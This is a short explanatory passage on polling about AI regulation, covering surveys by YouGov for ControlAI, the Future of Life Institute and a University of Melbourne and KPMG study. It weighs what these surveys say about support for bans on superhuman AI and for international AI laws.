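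The public seems to have little trust in technology executives. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Only 9 per cent trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation, and 60 per cent supported banning the development of AI smarter than humans.

Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure overstates support for a permanent ban because it includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe and controllable.

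The best evidence of public opinion on international rules comes from a University of Melbourne and KPMG study, which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between late 2024 and early 2025. About three-quarters thought international laws should govern AI. This is encouraging for supporters of a treaty, but the question did not mention inspections, sanctions or force, so people who want international laws on AI may still object to foreign inspectors in their own country.
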